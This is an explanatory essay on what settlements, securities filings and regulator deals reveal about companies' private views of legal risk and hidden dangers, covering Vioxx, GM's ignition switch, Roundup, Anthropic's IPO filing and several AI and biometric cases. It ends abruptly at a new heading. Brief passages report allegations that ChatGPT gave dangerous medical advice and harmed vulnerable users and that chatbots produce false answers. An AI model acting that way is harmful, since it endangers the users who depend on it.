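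The settlement is no easier to convert into a probability. About 47,000 plaintiffs had sued by then, so the payment came to roughly $103,000 each. If plaintiffs had a 29% chance of winning and winners received only $2 million after appeals, the average claim would have been worth about $580,000 at trial, nearly six times as much. The most likely explanation is that plaintiffs whose cases had reached juries had stronger evidence than most of those still waiting, many of whom would have struggled to prove that Vioxx caused their heart attacks.

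Legal costs make the settlement figure even harder to interpret. Merck spent about $500 million on its Vioxx defense in 2006 alone, and at that rate the settlement cost as much as ten more years of litigation. Merck might therefore have paid it even if it expected to win almost every remaining case, and would also have paid it if it privately feared $20 billion in verdicts. The $4.85 billion is consistent with almost any private estimate between those two. In hindsight, the analyst with the lowest estimate had come closest.

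### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, a deal it had felt "inordinate pressure" to make, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*. The company had no publicly traded shares at the time, so nobody can run an event study on the settlement. Even if its shares had traded, the effect would have been hard to detect, because the payment was less than 1% of the company's $183 billion valuation at the time, well within an ordinary day's price movement.

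Anthropic disclosed its views on its remaining legal risk on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. The filing includes risk factors, which are warnings about what could hurt the business. On copyright, Anthropic writes that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how certain doctrines apply to training modern AI models (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). It says it believes in good faith that its conduct is fair use, a defense that permits some copying without permission, but warns that it could still be liable.

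An outsider can't infer a probability from this, because any company with an unsettled legal question could truthfully write the first part, whether it put its chance of losing at 10% or at 60%. The claim of good faith also has a legal use. In American copyright law, a court can award statutory damages, which need no proof of actual loss, of up to $150,000 per work if the copying was willful and up to $30,000 if it was not. A defendant that sincerely believed its copying was lawful has an argument for the lower limit, so Anthropic has good reason to state that belief whatever odds its lawyers have given it.

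Potential damages are easier to estimate than the chance of losing. Music publishers are seeking more than $3 billion from Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. That figure is the number of songs multiplied by $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement. Without willful infringement the limit would be $600 million, and at the usual minimum of $750 a song the total would be $15 million. If Anthropic thought it would probably lose and had no better estimate within that range, the accounting rule that sets reserves at the low end would call for $15 million, half a percent of what the publishers want.

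Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so it could pay even the full $3 billion with little difficulty. Anthropic was much less financially secure when it felt it had to settle with the authors. A future copyright settlement of the same size would therefore be weaker evidence of fear and somewhat better evidence of what Anthropic thinks the claim is worth.

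Investors also find unresolved copyright litigation hard to quantify, which makes it a central risk for AI companies going public, according to Tamlin Bason of Bloomberg Intelligence in City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*. He considers fair use a plausible defense that won't necessarily work every time. The article's title reflects a view that OpenAI has wider exposure than Anthropic. Microsoft's combined figures don't separate AI claims from other claims, so they can't show how the large listed developers compare.

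### Why risk factors list everything

Anthropic's list of risks takes up 93 pages of its 335-page IPO filing. Long lists are common when companies go public, the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the warnings concern investors and neglect everyone else, though investors are the people who could sue over them.

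Buyers of newly issued shares can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 if the registration statement left out an important fact, but nobody can sue a company merely because it warned of a lawsuit that never came. Lawyers therefore list any risk that might matter, so a warning is very weak evidence that the company is worried. If 95% of companies that fear a copyright defeat mention the risk, and 90% of companies that don't fear one also mention it, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. A reader who saw a 20% chance that a company feared defeat would raise that estimate to only about 21% after reading the warning.

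Warnings also protect a company's more hopeful statements. American judges have long held that an optimistic forecast can't mislead investors if specific warnings came with it. Congress added a statutory version in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so a company going public relies on the judges' rule. That rule gives the company a reason to be specific about what could go wrong, but no comparable reason to say how likely it is, since plaintiffs could attack a stated 10% if the event occurred.

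The most extreme warning in Anthropic's S-1 filing is that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the probability of such an outcome at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Readers couldn't infer that estimate from the warning, because "could" would be just as accurate for a probability of 0.1%.

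Risk factors are somewhat informative. John Campbell and colleagues found in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014) that companies facing more risk write more about it, so the length of their risk factors helps to rank them. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held in cases against Alphabet and Facebook that a company may mislead investors by describing something as hypothetical when it has already happened. So when a careful company writes that an event "may" happen, that is some evidence that it hasn't happened yet, as far as the company's lawyers know.

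Changes in the wording of risk disclosures probably reveal the most, because the lawyers have a reason for making them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic amended its registration statement a week after its first filing. Citing internal estimates, it added that it "may imminently" meet a threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up its own progress. If Anthropic similarly revised its copyright warning, from stating that courts have not resolved the question to stating that it considers a loss reasonably possible, the change would be better evidence of its private view than the entire original text.

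## Whether settlements reveal hidden product dangers

Most of the evidence so far concerns legal risk. A firm's knowledge of hidden hazards is harder to study, because researchers have nothing to compare the settlements with unless someone exposes the danger. General Motors (GM) is an exception because, after it recalled millions of cars in 2014, investigators published what its lawyers had told the company while it was settling the first claims.

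### General Motors' ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could move the key out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine, the power steering and the airbags. GM's test drivers reported sudden shutdowns as early as 1999, according to *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016). In 2005 an employee whose car had shut off after hitting a pothole wrote to colleagues, "I'm thinking big recall."

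In 2014 GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, Valukas (2014) told senators that the engineers who looked into the stalling in 2004 and 2005 didn't know it disabled the airbags, so they saw no safety problem and debated whether a repair was worth the money. In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stiffer version but kept the old part number. Later investigators couldn't understand why cars with apparently the same switch had such different accident records before and after the 2008 model year.

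GM's outside lawyers were more worried than its engineers. They warned the company about punitive damages in October 2010, July 2011, April 2012 and April 2013, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015). The last warning came in a suit over Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt in 2010. An expert for her family's lawyers had X-rayed switches from two model years and found that they differed, which GM's outside lawyers called a "bombshell," according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). One outside lawyer wrote that jurors would see the delay as "proof positive" of willful misconduct and that "This case needs to be settled," according to Insurance Journal (2014). GM settled it for $5 million in September 2013.

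| When | What people at GM knew | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | The switch could shut off a moving car | Owners' complaints and a bulletin to dealers |
| 2006 | One engineer had approved a stiffer switch | Nothing, because the part number stayed the same |
| 2007 | Airbags were failing to deploy in some Cobalts | A crash investigation that pointed to the switch |
| 2010–2012 | Outside lawyers had warned of punitive damages three times | Separate lawsuits |
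| April 2013 | The switch had changed in 2006 | The Melton family's lawyers knew, but the public didn't |
| September 2013 | A jury might punish GM for nine years of delay | One more lawsuit had ended |
| February 2014 | GM began the recall | The recall |

The recall came 40 months after the first of those warnings and five months after the Melton settlement. GM settled some of the other switch cases confidentially, according to *Trial Lawyers Uncovered GM's Deadly Ignition Switch, but GM Refused to Listen* (2014), an article by Bordas & Bordas, a law firm that represents injured people.

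Suppose an outsider had somehow learned of the $5 million settlement in 2013. If the likely award was $10 million and a trial would have cost GM another $1 million, GM must have put its chance of losing at 40% or more. If a jury would have added $40 million in punitive damages, the minimum falls to 8%. Neither figure would have shown how alarmed GM's lawyers were. The lawyers could also settle for up to $5 million without the general counsel's approval, so that limit may have capped the payment. Even a perfect estimate of GM's odds in the Melton case would not have shown that about two million other cars had the same switch.

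GM's accounts would not have revealed the danger either. Its general counsel, Michael Millikin, told the senators that the company had recorded no reserves for punitive damages, had not informed its board of the warnings and had disclosed nothing to securities regulators before the recall. He said he first heard of the defect in February 2014.

Sources disagree about whether GM was hiding the hazard. Jennings and Trautman call the affair "an elaborate cover-up". Valukas blamed incompetence and neglect, according to Tim Murphy, who chaired the hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). Murphy himself wondered whether employees had withheld information in earlier lawsuits. GM later admitted to prosecutors that it had failed to disclose the defect. On Valukas's account, the engineers knew the switch was weak and the lawyers knew juries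 would be angry, but for years nobody connected the two facts. A settlement can reflect only what the people who approve it know, so even one made in good faith might have understated the danger.

### What a pattern of claims can show

People outside GM found the fault early, without seeing any settlement amounts. Valukas found that they had linked the switch to the airbags by 2007. They had examined a wreck from a fatal crash in Wisconsin and read other owners' complaints and GM's bulletin to its dealers.

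The number of claims means little without sales figures. Suppose that similar cars normally produce one airbag claim for every 100,000 sold. A model with 20 claims and two million sales is ordinary, but one with five claims and 100,000 sales has five times the normal rate. A rate at least that high would occur by chance in only about one in 270 models with the same sales.

ACC Docket's *A Failure to Start*, a reply to Valukas in a magazine for companies' own lawyers, argues that such patterns are obvious only in hindsight. In its invented example, yearly claims about the ignition rise from 3 to 12 over seven years. Claims about four other parts also drift upward, bringing the yearly total for all five from 96 to 134. If the ignition's share had stayed the same, one would expect about four ignition claims in the last year, and 12 or more would occur about once in 700 times. But a company that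 tracks 700 parts would see about one such jump a year by chance. The article is right that a rising count doesn't prove a defect, but the rise is still a good reason to read the 12 claim files.

The files would show whether the claims are similar. Cars crash for many reasons, but they rarely lose power just before a crash and then fail to deploy their airbags. A few claims with that sequence are stronger evidence of a shared cause than many claims that have only the model in common. Doctors reason the same way about mesothelioma, a cancer so rare without asbestos exposure that a few cases at one workplace raise suspicion.

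A design change can reveal even more. Suppose a company sells equal numbers of a car in two three-year periods and quietly replaces a part between them. The older cars produce 24 claims and the newer ones 2. Assume the older cars have covered twice the distance, since they have been on the road longer. If the part made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 400 times. Publicity and lawyers' advertising can't easily explain it, because they would bring in claims about both groups. GM's accident data had a similar drop. American evidence rules generally stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that the original design was defective, but those rules apply only in court.

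A firm that expects more claims should be willing to pay extra for a secret settlement, but defendants ask for secrecy so routinely that secrecy terms are weak evidence of a hidden danger.

Some states limit confidentiality terms when safety is at stake. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act makes an agreement unenforceable to the extent that it conceals a public hazard. Under a Texas court rule, some private settlements that restrict information about a probable danger to public health or safety count as court records, which are open to the public unless a judge seals them. The rule excludes the settlement amount. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a federal law, including after the GM recall, but none has passed.

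### Doctors who pay more than once

If settlements reveal something lasting about a defendant, defendants who have paid before should be more likely to pay again. Researchers can test this on American doctors because insurers must report to a federal database every malpractice payment they make on a doctor's behalf.

David Studdert and colleagues (2016) studied 66,426 paid claims against 54,099 doctors from 2005 to 2014. About 1% of all doctors accounted for 32% of the paid claims. Doctors who had already paid three claims were about three times as likely to pay another as doctors who had paid one, and had a 24% chance of doing so within two years.

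Claims may also lead to more claims without any lasting fault in the doctor. Lawyers may look for doctors with a record of paying, which researchers call the "blood in the water" effect. David Hyman, Bernard Black and colleagues (2023) tested for it in *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, which compares two consecutive five-year periods:

| Paid claims in the first period | Doctors | Share with a paid claim in the second period |
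|---|---|---|
| None | 841,961 | 3.3% |
| One | 34,512 | 12.4% |
| Two | 4,189 | 22.4% |
| Three or more | 1,214 | 37% |

The link between past and future claims was about as strong in states that publish doctors' paid claims as in states that don't. If lawyers were targeting doctors known to have paid, the link should have been stronger where they could look up those payments. The pattern therefore probably reflects the doctors or their work, which may include riskier patients or more operations as well as worse care.

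Even so, a single payment is only a modest warning, since 88% of the doctors with one paid claim had none in the next five years. A clean record is also only modest reassurance, since the figures in the table imply that about 83% of the doctors with a paid claim in the second period had none in the first.

### Early-warning reports

For cars, outsiders have something closer to a full count of claims. Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after Firestone tires failed on Ford Explorers in a series of fatal crashes. Under the act, large carmakers must report every quarter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on claims that blame a possible defect for a death or injury. Each entry gives the model, the model year, the number of people hurt and a code for the part involved. Carmakers also report totals for complaints, property damage and warranty repairs.

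These reports avoid much of the secrecy problem. Carmakers have to report the claim itself, so a later confidential settlement doesn't remove it from the record, and the public can see the death and injury entries.

GM filed 2,004 death and injury reports through 2013 on the models it later recalled, according to *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, from the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group. The reporting system had no code for ignition switches, and GM listed the part in Melton's death as "Unknown". It did the same for the 2006 Wisconsin crash, although a federal investigation had noted that the switch had moved. The 2,004 reports include crashes unrelated to the switch. They come to about one for every 1,100 cars recalled in the United States, but judging whether that is high would require the rate for similar cars.

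In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed investigating airbag failures in the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 reports from GM field staff. An agency panel rejected the proposal because it saw no clear trend compared with similar cars.

There is little evidence on whether early-warning reports generally predict recalls. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2015 that the reports' part categories were too broad and that NHTSA did not follow standard statistical practice, such as first estimating what the data would look like without a defect. One missed defect can't show that the reports are useless, particularly if the agency was analyzing them badly. Researchers could test them by comparing every model's reports with its later recalls.

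### Roundup and the disputed science

Firms can also agree to large settlements while experts still disagree about whether a product is dangerous. Monsanto's weed killer Roundup long relied on glyphosate, the world's most widely used herbicide. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has concluded that it is not likely to cause cancer when used as directed. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 and has since faced about 200,000 claims, many from people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer.

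*Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer* (Lieb, 2026) reports that a Missouri judge approved a class settlement of up to $7.25 billion on 20 November 2026. Bayer denies that Roundup causes cancer, and had earlier set aside $16 billion for the litigation. Together, these sums come to about $116,000 for each of the 200,000 claims, or less counting the future patients the new deal covers. Trying a single cancer case could easily cost more than that, so Bayer might pay these amounts whether or not it privately believed that Roundup causes cancer.

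The number of Roundup claims is no better as evidence, because many people have used the product and lymphoma is common without it. About 80,000 Americans develop non-Hodgkin lymphoma each year. If one in ten of them had used Roundup, a decade would produce 80,000 possible plaintiffs even if the product had never harmed anyone. The Cobalt's sequence of failures, by contrast, was rare without a defect.

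Publicity and the prospect of a settlement then bring in more claims. Hinton, McKnight and Grandi note in *The Verdict Valuation Paradox* that an expected mass settlement encourages people to file and lawyers to recruit clients. About 2,000 sexual abuse cases were pending against the Boy Scouts of America before its bankruptcy, which drew more than 80,000 claims. Many of the later claims may well be true, since victims of abuse often stay silent for years and filing had become much easier. But the 40-fold increase does not mean that abuse had increased or that the organization had known of 40 times as much abuse.

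Something similar happened after GM's ignition-switch recall. GM set up a compensation fund that ignored driver negligence and let people who had already settled apply for more. The fund received 4,343 claims and approved 399, for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. GM had linked only 13 deaths to the switch when it announced the fund. Publicity therefore brought in thousands of claims that failed, but also claims for many deaths that GM had not counted. An outsider looking for a hidden hazard will learn most from claims filed before the first news stories and lawyers' advertisements.

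Bayer also removed glyphosate from the Roundup it sells to American households. Many of the claims had come from people who used it on lawns and gardens, so the change would make sense even if Bayer was worried only about lawsuits. Bayer still sells glyphosate to farmers, who often have much more exposure. That fits a legal motive better than a private belief that the chemical is dangerous, though farm sales may be too valuable to give up. A design change is stronger evidence of a known hazard when the company has little legal reason to make it. GM changed its switch before most of the lawsuits, while Bayer changed its formula after thousands of them.

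The Roundup settlement also shows how an approved price can become outdated. Bayer and the plaintiffs' lawyers proposed the deal in February 2026. On 25 June the Supreme Court ruled seven to two in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that federal law bars state claims over a missing cancer warning when the EPA has approved the label without one (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Most of the claims in the class action relied on this failure-to-warn theory, according to Goldfarb's *What Durnell Ruling Means For Mo. Roundup Settlement*. In October a Missouri jury sided with Bayer in a case that relied on other theories, including design defects and fraud.

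The maximum payment was still $7.25 billion in November, but that figure would have overstated Bayer's view of its legal risk by then, because the company had agreed to it while the warning claims were still viable. Bayer will also pay over as many as 21 years. Equal payments discounted at 6% a year would be worth about $4 billion today, and larger early payments would raise that value. The Supreme Court's decision greatly reduced the value of the remaining claims, but it concerned who controls pesticide labels and did not resolve whether glyphosate causes cancer.

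## Settlements with regulators and prosecutors

In September 2015, GM agreed to pay $900 million to end a federal criminal case over its ignition switch. The deal included a published statement of facts, in which GM admitted that it had not disclosed the defect and had misled customers about the cars' safety. Settlements with public authorities often include such a statement, but its value as evidence depends on who wrote it and whether the company had to accept it.

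### Who proposes the terms

GM had signed a deferred prosecution agreement. In these agreements, prosecutors file a criminal charge but promise to drop it, often after about three years, if the company pays, cooperates and improves its controls. Lawyers for the two sides negotiate the terms, and the company normally has to accept the agreement's statement of facts and never contradict it in public. If the company breaks the agreement, prosecutors can use the statement against it at trial. A company therefore has a strong reason not to sign a false statement, though its lawyers will try to keep the worst details out.

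Most civil cases end in a consent order. At the FTC, the staff draft a complaint and negotiate an order with the company, the commissioners vote, and the public usually has 30 days to comment before the order becomes final. The complaint gives only the agency's account, which no court has tested.

In a European Union commitment decision, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, describes its concerns and the company proposes changes to meet them. The Commission asks rivals and customers for their views and, if satisfied, makes the changes binding without deciding whether the company broke the law. It isn't supposed to use this procedure when it intends to impose a fine, so the company pays no fine, whatever its chance of losing.

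Outsiders sometimes learn of a failed offer because the Commission has to justify rejecting it. Meta offered to let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee, but regulators considered the fee too high for competitors to afford. In June 2026 they ordered Meta to restore access until their investigation ends, according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. Meta said it would appeal. It could face fines of up to 10% of annual revenue if it disobeyed the order. The failed offer shows that Meta preferred a fight to giving its rivals cheap access, but not whether it expected to win or just valued keeping them out.

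### What a no-admission clause means

A no-admission clause lets a company accept a penalty without conceding the allegations. Since a 1979 Supreme Court decision, *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore*, private plaintiffs have been able to rely on findings from a government case that a company lost. A settlement without admissions gives them no such findings. Because this protection is valuable to guilty and innocent companies alike, the clause is very weak evidence about what the company did.

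In 2011 Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve a $285 million settlement between Citigroup and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), partly because nobody had admitted or proved the facts. An appeals court overturned the refusal in 2014, writing that "consent decrees are primarily about pragmatism."

For 54 years the SEC also refused to settle a case involving a sanction unless the defendant promised not to deny the allegations in public. If a defendant broke the promise, the SEC could ask a court to reopen the case, though the agency now concedes that this threat was more theoretical than real, according to AltsWire. The SEC dropped the policy on 18 May 2026, according to Newsfile's *SEC Rescinds Policy Regarding Denials of Settlements in Enforcement Actions* (2026). It can still choose whether to require admissions when it settles, and it will not enforce the old promises, as Troutman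 Pepper Locke's *SEC Formally Rescinds ‘No Deny’ Settlement Policy* (2026) explains.

Before the change, an outsider could infer nothing from a settling company's silence, but now the company can choose whether to deny the allegations. Suppose 90% of companies that expected to win at trial deny the allegations after settling, and 70% of those that expected to lose do the same. An outsider would learn little from a denial, but silence would be three times as likely from a company that had expected to lose as from one that had expected to win. These percentages are invented, and it is too early to measure the real ones. A company may also keep quiet because it has other business before the SEC.

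### Large payments for small risks

A company that loses to the government may lose far more than the fine. A hospital chain can lose the right to bill Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, and a defense supplier can lose its contracts. Lawyers call such losses collateral consequences. If L is the collateral loss from a defeat, the floor on the firm's estimate of its chance of losing becomes

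p_d ≥ (S − c_d) / (J + L)

Suppose a trial would cost a firm 10, and losing it would mean a fine of 50 and the loss of a license worth 1,000. If the firm pays 40 to settle, it must have put its chance of losing at about 3% or more. An outsider who didn't know about the license would calculate (40 − 10)/50, or 60%.

A criminal charge can damage a firm before any verdict. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost many of its clients after prosecutors charged it in 2002 over its work for Enron, and it had all but disappeared by the time the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005. If a charge alone would cost the company in the example 1,000, that loss should be counted with the trial costs. The payment of 40 then sets no floor, because the company would pay it even if it were certain to be acquitted.

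However, only losses that a settlement would prevent count. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 companies that the SEC pursued over misleading accounts. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the estimated loss of reputation was more than 7.5 times all legal penalties combined. Much of that loss occurs when customers and lenders learn of the misconduct, and settling doesn't undo it.

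A private plaintiff won't accept less than a trial is worth to her, but a government agency can, because it usually sends the money to the Treasury or to victims. It may accept 5 for a claim with a trial value of 40 because it wants a quick order to warn the rest of the industry. A low payment is therefore poor evidence of a weak case. An agency that wants publicity may instead push for a large headline figure that the company pays slowly or only in part.

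Agencies also choose which cases to bring, because they can investigate only a small share of possible violations and want to avoid embarrassing defeats. A company they sue therefore probably has a higher chance of losing than one facing an average private suit. An outsider can infer this from the complaint, before anyone agrees on a payment.

### What determines the size of a penalty

In federal criminal cases, the sentencing guidelines make fines depend on more than the harm done. Judges start from a base fine, often the company's gain or the victims' loss, and multiply it according to a culpability score. Every company starts at 5 points. If senior people took part, a company with at least 5,000 employees gets 5 more. A company that reports itself promptly, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility loses 5 points.

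| Company, with the same base fine of 20 | Score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| Large, senior people took part, no cooperation | 10 | 40–80 |
| Large, senior people took part, reported itself and cooperated | 5 | 20–40 |
| Fewer than 10 employees, reported itself and cooperated | 0 | 1–4 |

Prosecutors use the same calculation as a starting point for settlements, so an outsider who saw fines of 60 and 2 could wrongly conclude that one company had done thirty times as much harm. The final fine can also fall outside the range. When the engineering company Siemens settled a bribery case in 2008, the guideline range started at $1.35 billion, but Siemens paid a criminal fine of about $450 million after cooperating extensively. It also pleaded guilty to accounting offenses instead of bribery, which helped it remain eligible for government contracts.

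Studies of actual penalties find that they depend on other factors besides the gravity of the violation. Stephen Choi and Kevin Davis examined foreign bribery cases from 2004 to 2011 and found that penalties were higher for violations in poorer countries with weaker anti-bribery institutions, even after allowing for the size of the bribe. Maria Correia found in 2014 that politically connected companies were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid lower penalties when they did.

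Rebecca Files's 2012 study of companies that corrected their accounts found that cooperation made an SEC sanction more likely, perhaps because it gave the agency evidence, but reduced the amount. Two companies could therefore pay the same amount even though one handed over proof and received a discount, while the other revealed little and paid the full penalty on a weaker case. Researchers seldom see the agency's evidence, so they can't easily separate its strength from the seriousness of the conduct.

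### Deals over AI and biometric data

Texas has collected the largest sums over biometric data, such as face geometry and voiceprints. Its law allows a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Meta paid $1.4 billion in 2024 over a Facebook feature that recognized faces in users' photos. Google paid $1.375 billion in 2025 to settle three suits, only one of which was about biometric data.

The legal maximum is almost useless for estimating either company's odds. If Meta had violated the law once for each of a million Texans, the maximum would have been $25 billion, and its payment would be 5.6% of that. With 20 million Texans, the maximum would have been $500 billion and the payment 0.3%. A judge would be unlikely to award $500 billion, so an outsider has to guess the realistic penalty before estimating the odds.

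FTC settlements over AI have the opposite problem. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so even a company certain to lose may pay little. DoNotPay, which sold what it called a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000. According to the FTC (2026), Cox Media Group and two other firms paid a total of $930,000 over allegedly false claims about "Active Listening", an AI-powered marketing service.

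The table compares the main deals and adds Meta's 2026 settlement with the states over harm to teenagers. That case concerned social media, but some state officials treat it as a precedent for chatbots.

| Deal | Legal maximum | Payment | Main conduct terms | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Rite Aid, face recognition in stores (2023) | Usually no fine for a first offense | None | Five-year ban on the technology, deletion of images | It "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations |
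| Texas and Meta, face recognition (2024) | $25,000 per violation | $1.4 billion over five years | Tell the state about projects the law may cover | Pleased to settle, and might build data centers in Texas |
| FTC and DoNotPay, "robot lawyer" (2025) | Usually no fine for a first offense | $193,000 | Warn past customers, make no unproven claims of matching a lawyer | Settled without admitting liability |
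| Texas and Google, biometric and other data (2025) | $25,000 per biometric violation | $1.375 billion for three suits | No new product changes | The claims were old, and it had long since changed its policies |
| Italy and DeepSeek, false chatbot answers (2026) | €10 million | None | Permanent warnings, investment in reducing errors | No AI company can fully prevent such errors |
| 47 states and others with Meta, harm to teenagers (2026) | Set per violation; four states sought about $200 billion | Up to $17.1 billion over ten years | Daily time limit, overnight block | The terms are a "new industry standard" that rivals should adopt |

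Italy's consumer authority closed cases against the chatbot companies DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI without finding that any of them had broken the law. The companies agreed to show permanent warnings in Italian that chatbots can make things up, or "hallucinate" (Italian Competition Authority, 2026). DeepSeek proposed the commitments that ended its case, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026). It also told the authority that no method can fully eliminate hallucinations and that every AI company has this problem (summarized by GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers). Any regular user would have noticed that chatbots hallucinate, so outsiders learn almost nothing from the warnings about what DeepSeek privately knew.

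### Money or conduct

A change in conduct can cost a company more than the payment, so it belongs in the calculation. Let K be the cost of the changes a company accepts. If a court would order the same changes after a defeat, the floor becomes

p_d ≥ (S + K − c_d) / (J + L + K)

In the license example, a payment of 40 implied about a 3% chance of losing. If the company also accepted changes that would cost it 200, the floor on that chance would rise to 230/1,250, or about 18%. Changes that cost nothing don't affect the floor.

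In several of the deals in the table, K was small because the company had already stopped the disputed conduct. Meta shut down its face recognition feature in 2021, before Texas sued. Rite Aid stopped using face recognition more than three years before it accepted the ban. Google also appears to have paid to end old disputes, and the terms give no sign that it was protecting a current product.

Meta's 2026 settlement with state attorneys general limits teenagers to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, and by default neither app will open for them between midnight and 6 a.m. (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). These terms should reduce Meta's revenue, since it earns money from the time people spend on its apps, so it would be unlikely to accept them for a claim it considered worthless. Meta signed in the second week of trial,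 after more than two years of talks (PPC Land, 2026), so the saving in legal costs explains little of the deal.

The payment is harder to interpret. The $17.1 billion is 8.6% of the $200 billion that the states sought, but only four states were on trial, while 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories share the payment (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026)). The judge might also have awarded far less than $200 billion. Meta also faced many private suits, which a verdict against it could have strengthened.

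Meta owes about $5.3 billion of the total only if Google and TikTok each pay a similar amount and adopt three of the same changes. Yet Meta (2026) has publicly urged both companies to adopt the measures. If it means this, having its rivals under the same limits is worth at least $5.3 billion to Meta, spread over several years. That would be rare evidence of how much business it expects to lose if it acts alone. But Meta may think its rivals will refuse, in which case it can look responsible by asking them to join without expecting to pay the $5.3 billion.

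Critics think the terms burden Meta less than they appear to. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, argues that much of the settlement only makes Meta keep earlier promises, and that teenagers must opt in to the feed without personalized recommendations. New Mexico's attorney general says the deal leaves out protections the state had already won at trial (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). Conduct terms are useful evidence only when an outsider can tell new restrictions from existing ones, which requires checking what the company was already doing.

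With that check, conduct terms generally reveal more than the amount paid, because they identify the product feature that the government thinks is harmful. An outsider can then look for other evidence about that feature. The complaint can also help, even when the firm pays nothing. In 2025, Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, settled with the FTC without paying. The FTC alleged that the tool, advertised as 98% accurate, was right only 53% of the time on general text.

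An agency can withdraw even a conduct order for reasons unrelated to the company's behavior. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generated customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, it set the order aside as an unjustified burden on AI innovation. The reversal reflected the agency's new priorities and is not evidence about whether the tool had produced fake reviews.

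American states are now bringing larger cases against chatbot makers. On the day of the Meta deal, Colorado's attorney general called chatbots "a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). In October, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's companies over sexualized images made with the chatbot Grok. The companies' AI business replied that it had acted promptly against misuse by "bad actors" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

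Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Because OpenAI's value depends on its next model, such an order could cost it far more than any fine. OpenAI might therefore pay a very large sum to settle even if it privately put Florida's chance of winning at a few percent. Agreeing to outside checks on new models would be much stronger evidence than a large payment that it feared losing.

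A company can reverse changes that no order requires it to keep. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features before its owner went bankrupt in 2026. Forty attorneys general warned in October that a buyer could undo those limits (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The company planned to auction the platform on 1 December along with the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026).

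## Settlements of private claims against AI companies

Private plaintiffs have settled with AI companies over copied books and songs and over the deaths of users. The largest and best documented of these settlements resolved *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued over pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded while developing its Claude models. Outsiders can read the settlement agreement, the judges' reasons for approving it, and the class lawyers' list of ways they might have lost, but they cannot infer from these records how likely Anthropic thought it was to lose.

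### How the authors' case reached a deal

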